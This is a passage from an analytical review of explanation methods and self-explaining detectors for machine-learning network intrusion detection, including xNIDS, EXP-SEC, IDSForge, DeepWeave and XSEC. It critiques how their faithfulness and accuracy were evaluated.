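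The attack name doesn't need to change in this test, because the attack is the same. "Brute force" is the right name for the password-guessing alert whether the detector measures volume or counts failed logins. But a written reason that cites the 200 failed logins should appear only with the detector that counts them.

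## Do explainers and detectors designed for network traffic do better?

SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients are general-purpose explainers. They usually explain one record at a time and treat its features as a flat list, although earlier packets may have contributed to the alert and many traffic features only have meaning together. Some researchers have designed explainers that account for these dependencies, and others have designed detectors whose own rules serve as the explanation.

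### xNIDS

*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an explainer for detectors whose output depends on a series of inputs, such as packets. The person explaining an alert usually doesn't know how long that series is, so xNIDS searches for the length. It runs the detector on the current packet and the l packets before it, and compares the score with the original. If the scores differ by 0.01 or more, it doubles l; otherwise it halves l. It stops after at most ten changes. It then tries leaving out all packets from one host or of one protocol, and discards them if the score stays within 0.01 of the original.

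This search finds packets that are enough to reproduce the score. In a flood of near-identical packets, many different subsets might be enough, so xNIDS may discard a packet that the detector used. But some search of this kind is necessary, because for 26 to 36 percent of the anomalies that Wei and colleagues tested, the current input alone did not contain enough information for a meaningful explanation.

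Like LIME, xNIDS next makes altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the detector's scores. It samples recent packets more often than old ones, on the assumption that recent packets influence the score more. That suits many neural networks with a fading memory, but not necessarily every detector. If a scan at the start of the series triggered the alert, few copies would alter the scan, and its coefficient would be based on little data. Wei and colleagues allow equal weights for such cases.

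The linear model also takes account of groups of dependent features. A TCP source port, for example, has meaning only in a TCP packet. The fit minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)² + (1 − α)λ Σ_q √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the detector's score for copy i, gᵢ is the linear model's score, n is the number of copies, β_q holds the coefficients of group q, and p_q is the number of features in that group. The second term pushes whole groups of coefficients to zero, and the third does the same for single features. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the group penalty dominates.

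xNIDS uses the detector's own grouping if it is available, and otherwise clusters features that are correlated. Clustering can mislead. If the port and the time-to-live always change together, they will probably land in one group and enter the explanation together, even if the detector reads only the time-to-live. Grouping also doesn't guarantee that the altered packets could exist, which is the problem that *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* addresses.

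Wei and colleagues compared xNIDS with five other explainers on four neural detectors: Kitsune; ODDS, which detects bots; and RNN-IDS and AE-IDS, which they ran on NSL-KDD. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for up to ten features, where lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network's layers.

| Explainer | Kitsune | ODDS | RNN-IDS | AE-IDS |
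|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNIDS | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| LRP | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| LEMNA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

xNIDS came first on every detector, which was a strong result in 2023. Part of its lead may come from extra information, because it used the detectors' own feature groups and could draw on earlier packets, which the other explainers ignored. The comparison also lacks a random ranking as a control. LEMNA, which did worst on three of the four detectors, assumes that neighbouring features matter about equally. Wei and colleagues point out that this is not true of packet headers, where the TCP and UDP fields are adjacent but mutually exclusive.

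### From an explanation to a blocking rule

xNIDS also turns its explanations into rules for firewalls and similar tools. It counts how many of the packets involved share an address, a port or a protocol. If the largest count is for a port or protocol, the rule covers several hosts. If it is for an address, the rule covers the whole host when the explanation lists several ports or protocols, and a single flow when it doesn't. The operator's blocking strategy can then widen or narrow the rule before a template translates it for a tool such as iptables.

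In one published example, the explanation lists TCP, the SYN flag and a source address. Twelve packets share an address and nine share a protocol, so the rule should cover one flow. But the operator has chosen the aggressive strategy, which blocks hosts instead of flows, so the final rule drops everything from that address for 600 seconds, regardless of protocol or flags. A faithful explanation can therefore lead to a rule that blocks traffic the detector would have accepted.

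The aggressive strategy blocked 97 percent of malicious traffic on average, but also a lot of benign traffic. The passive strategy, which blocks only flows, stopped 74 percent of malicious traffic and 0.3 percent of benign traffic. A middle option, which leaves the scope as calculated, stopped 96 percent of malicious traffic and 1.5 percent of benign traffic. These figures matter to an operator, but they are not evidence of faithfulness, because a rule that blocks the attacker's address will stop the attack whether or not the detector used that address.

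### EXP-SEC

The newest explainer of this kind is EXP-SEC, which Kumar and Thing (2026) present in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. EXP-SEC first isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. An engineer could check this step by removing that traffic and rerunning the detector. If the alert remained, the explanation would describe traffic that wasn't necessary to trigger it.

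EXP-SEC then explains the decision in terms of groups of features. xNIDS puts each feature in exactly one group, whereas EXP-SEC lets groups overlap and treats some groups as more important than others. Overlap could help with Kitsune, for example, where a statistic about one sender's traffic over the last minute belongs both with the other one-minute statistics and with the same sender's statistics over shorter windows. Finally, a mapping module translates the features and groups into terms that analysts use.

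Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC beat xNIDS on measures of usefulness that account for groups and their overlaps. The two performed similarly on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability. Descriptive accuracy is the deletion test, so these results give no reason to think EXP-SEC is more faithful than xNIDS. The group-level measures also favour EXP-SEC because it is built around overlapping groups. EXP-SEC may well be easier for analysts to use, but translating attributions into analysts' terms adds a step at which a faithful explanation can become misleading.

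### IDSForge

IDSForge, the system that Fu and colleagues built, needs no separate explainer. It learns from benign traffic alone. During training, a neural network maps each benign flow to a lower and an upper bound for each feature, which together form a box around the flow. For example, it might map an encrypted web connection with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets from the client to the rule

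430 ≤ mean packet length ≤ 610 and 9 ≤ client packets ≤ 22.

The training objective penalises narrow boxes, which would flag new but harmless behaviour, and boxes that contain few benign flows for their volume, which would admit attacks. It also requires a second network to reconstruct the flow from any point in its box. A mask drops features that don't help, which keeps the rules short.

IDSForge then merges the boxes without changing the region they cover and loads them into Suricata as a separate set of rules for each server. No neural network runs after that. A flow that matches none of its server's rules raises an alert, and the explanation lists which of the nearest rule's conditions the flow fails.

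The choice of nearest rule can affect which reason the analyst sees. Suppose a server has the rule above and a second one that accepts 100 to 200 bytes and 30 to 60 packets. A flow with 500 bytes and 40 packets fails the first rule on its packet count and the second on its packet length. IDSForge divides each feature by its range before measuring distance. If lengths range from 0 to 1,500 bytes and counts from 0 to 100, the distances are 18/100 = 0.18 and 300/1,500 = 0.20, so the explanation is that the flow has too many packets. If counts range only from 0 to 60, the first distance becomes 0.30, and the explanation is that the packets are too long. Both explanations are true, and correcting either feature would clear the alert, but each is incomplete because the flow triggers the alert by failing both rules.

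IDSForge had the highest F1 score of ten detectors on all six datasets in the study, between 98.8 and 99.9 percent. On CIC-IDS2017 it scored 99.65 percent. ET-BERT, a neural network trained with attack labels, scored 99.63, the best of the other anomaly detectors scored 94.14, and Kitsune scored 54.99. The test sets contained equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, which makes every detector look better than it would in use. IDSForge accepted 99.66 percent of benign flows in CIC-IDS2017. At that rate, a million flows, 100 of them malicious, would produce about 3,400 false alarms along with 100 real ones.

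Fu and colleagues report a fidelity of 100 percent, which they acknowledge is true by definition because the rules are the detector. For comparison, they trained an ordinary autoencoder and applied post-hoc explanation methods to it. The best surrogate, SCD-Tree, matched its decisions on 93 to 95 percent of flows. LIME and LEMNA matched them on less than 17 percent, but Fu and colleagues had combined each method's local explanations into a classifier for all traffic, a use neither method is meant for.

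### DeepWeave

*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a neural network in use and combines it with rules. The network gives each class a probability, while software builds the rules from labelled traffic. The software finds features that differ between an attack and benign traffic, sets thresholds at quantiles of the benign values, joins up to three conditions into a rule, and tests the rule on separate data. A "sufficient" rule must have a precision of at least 90 percent and match no more than 1.5 percent of benign flows. A "helper" rule can be less precise but must match at least 35 percent of the attack's flows.

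DeepWeave has several ways of combining the two kinds of evidence. In the one called Guarded, an attack label requires the network and at least one rule to support it. If N, S and H are the probabilities from the network, a sufficient rule and a helper rule, and the three are independent, then

P(attack) = N × [1 − (1 − S)(1 − H)].

For N = 0.9, S = 0.8 and H = 0.5, this gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81. Each combination that supports the label is a proof path. The network and the sufficient rule form one path, with a probability of 0.72, and the network and the helper rule form another, with a probability of 0.45. Adding these probabilities would count their overlap of 0.36 twice, so the program subtracts it once. The explanation lists the most influential paths, with the feature values and thresholds in each rule.

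The table gives macro F1 scores on CIC-IDS2017 for different numbers of labelled examples per attack class. The neural network in the third column has the same design as the one in DeepWeave.

| Examples per class | DeepWeave (Guarded) | Neural network alone | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.595 | 0.679 | 0.574 |
| 1,000 | 0.904 | 0.762 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
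| 5,000 | 0.921 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| 10,000 | 0.925 | about 0.79 | 0.891 | 0.936 |

DeepWeave's lead is largest when there are few labeled examples, but Saad and colleagues built its rules from a larger pool of past traffic, so the detectors in the first row did not all have the same information. With 10,000 examples, gradient boosting was slightly better than DeepWeave. On individual packets, a random forest overtook DeepWeave at 5,000 examples, scoring 0.995 against 0.985 for DeepWeave's best version.

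### Is DeepWeave's deletion test fair?

Saad and colleagues deleted the conditions in DeepWeave's explanations and measured how much of the predicted class's probability remained. A smaller remainder indicates a more faithful explanation. They ran the same test on the features that SHAP and Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

| Explanation | Top 1 removed | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
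| DeepWeave | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

DeepWeave's explanations contain only 2.4 conditions on average, so the later columns mostly show the effect of removing the whole explanation again. The gap is very large, but the first row is for the Guarded version of DeepWeave, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients explained the neural network alone. The audit of privacy-preserving detectors found that deletion scores depend on the detector as well as the explanation.

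Guarded makes a large drop almost inevitable. Removing any condition from a rule breaks it, and Guarded can't assign an attack label without a rule, so the first deletion causes nearly all of the drop. Safety Net, another version of DeepWeave, needs support from either the network or a rule. With the probabilities from the earlier example, its score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.99. If both rules fail and the network's output stays the same, Guarded's score falls from 0.81 to 0, but Safety Net's falls only to 0.9. Safety Net would keep 91% of its original score, about the same share as the neural network keeps after losing SHAP's top feature, although its proof paths would be just as accurate as Guarded's.

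The neural network also receives 79 features, many of which overlap, such as the standard deviation and the variance of packet length. If it relies on interchangeable features, deleting one could leave 0.9 of the probability even when the explanation is correct. Saad and colleagues do not compare deleting SHAP's features with deleting random ones, which would show whether SHAP had found the features that mattered most.

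They also don't make clear what they removed. They write that they "nullify" features, but setting a feature to zero would still satisfy a condition such as "near-zero flow duration". If they switched off the condition instead, they changed DeepWeave in a way that has no equivalent for the neural network.

The test does support the narrower claim that the rule in the explanation was usually necessary for a Guarded alert. To compare explanation methods, a researcher should run SHAP and Integrated Gradients on DeepWeave itself, replace the same number of features for each method, and include random features as a control. Repeating this with Safety Net would show how much of the result comes from Guarded's design.

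A second comparison has a similar weakness. After retraining on different samples, DeepWeave gave the same main rule for 96.4 percent of flows, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave the same top feature for 24.3 and 18.8 percent. But DeepWeave selected from a small, fixed set of rules, while the other methods ranked 79 features of a network that retraining had changed.

### Should the detector explain itself?

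Fu and colleagues cite a 2019 article in which Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her argument is strong for intrusion detection because a post-hoc explanation can always differ from the detector, whereas an engineer who edits or deletes a bad rule in IDSForge changes the detector itself. Interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate, either. On eight features from CIC-IDS2017, Fu and colleagues found that a plain decision tree had an F1 score of 99.4 percent, compared with 96.3 for a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. However, that comparison used one simulated dataset, and in the DeepWeave results, opaque models outperformed interpretable ones when labels were plentiful.

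One reply is that many "self-explaining" detectors still contain a part that nobody can interpret. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) describes XSEC, which compares a record with prototypes, learned patterns that represent each class. Each prototype has a mask that selects certain features. A neural network encodes those features, and XSEC scores how similar the encoding is to the prototype. To produce an explanation, XSEC adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes, weighted by their scores.

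The explanation can be unfaithful even though predictions depend only on these scores, because each prototype assigns equal credit to every feature in its mask. If a mask selects the port and the time-to-live, but the neural network uses only the time-to-live, both still get equal credit. Conditional Shapley values can also credit unused features, so building the explanation into the detector has not removed this error.

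DeepWeave's proofs also contain an unexplained part, because the neural network's probability enters them as a single number. This part matters more as training data grows. Sufficient rules accounted for 84.5 percent of attack alerts with five examples per class, but only 46.3 percent with 500, as the detector relied more on broad helper rules that need the network's support. Saad and colleagues removed by hand any rules that reflected known flaws in the datasets, but deleting a rule about a port doesn't stop the network from using that port. Some of the remaining rules also rely on port numbers that may be specific to the test data, though readers can see this in the explanation.

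IDSForge avoids this objection because it no longer uses its neural network when it inspects traffic. But it needed 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017, which would take an engineer 44 hours to read at ten seconds each. An analyst can still understand one alert from one short rule, and an engineer can review one server at a time, but the claim that operators can audit the detector is much weaker for the whole set than for a single rule.

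Many organisations can't replace the detector they have, because it may be part of a commercial product or catch attacks that a rule-based replacement would miss. xNIDS needs only a detector's outputs and some recent traffic, so it can explain a detector that the organisation can't change. Running IDSForge alongside the existing detector would not explain that detector's alerts. If both flagged a flow, the failed rule would explain IDSForge's alert, but the existing detector might have reacted to something else.
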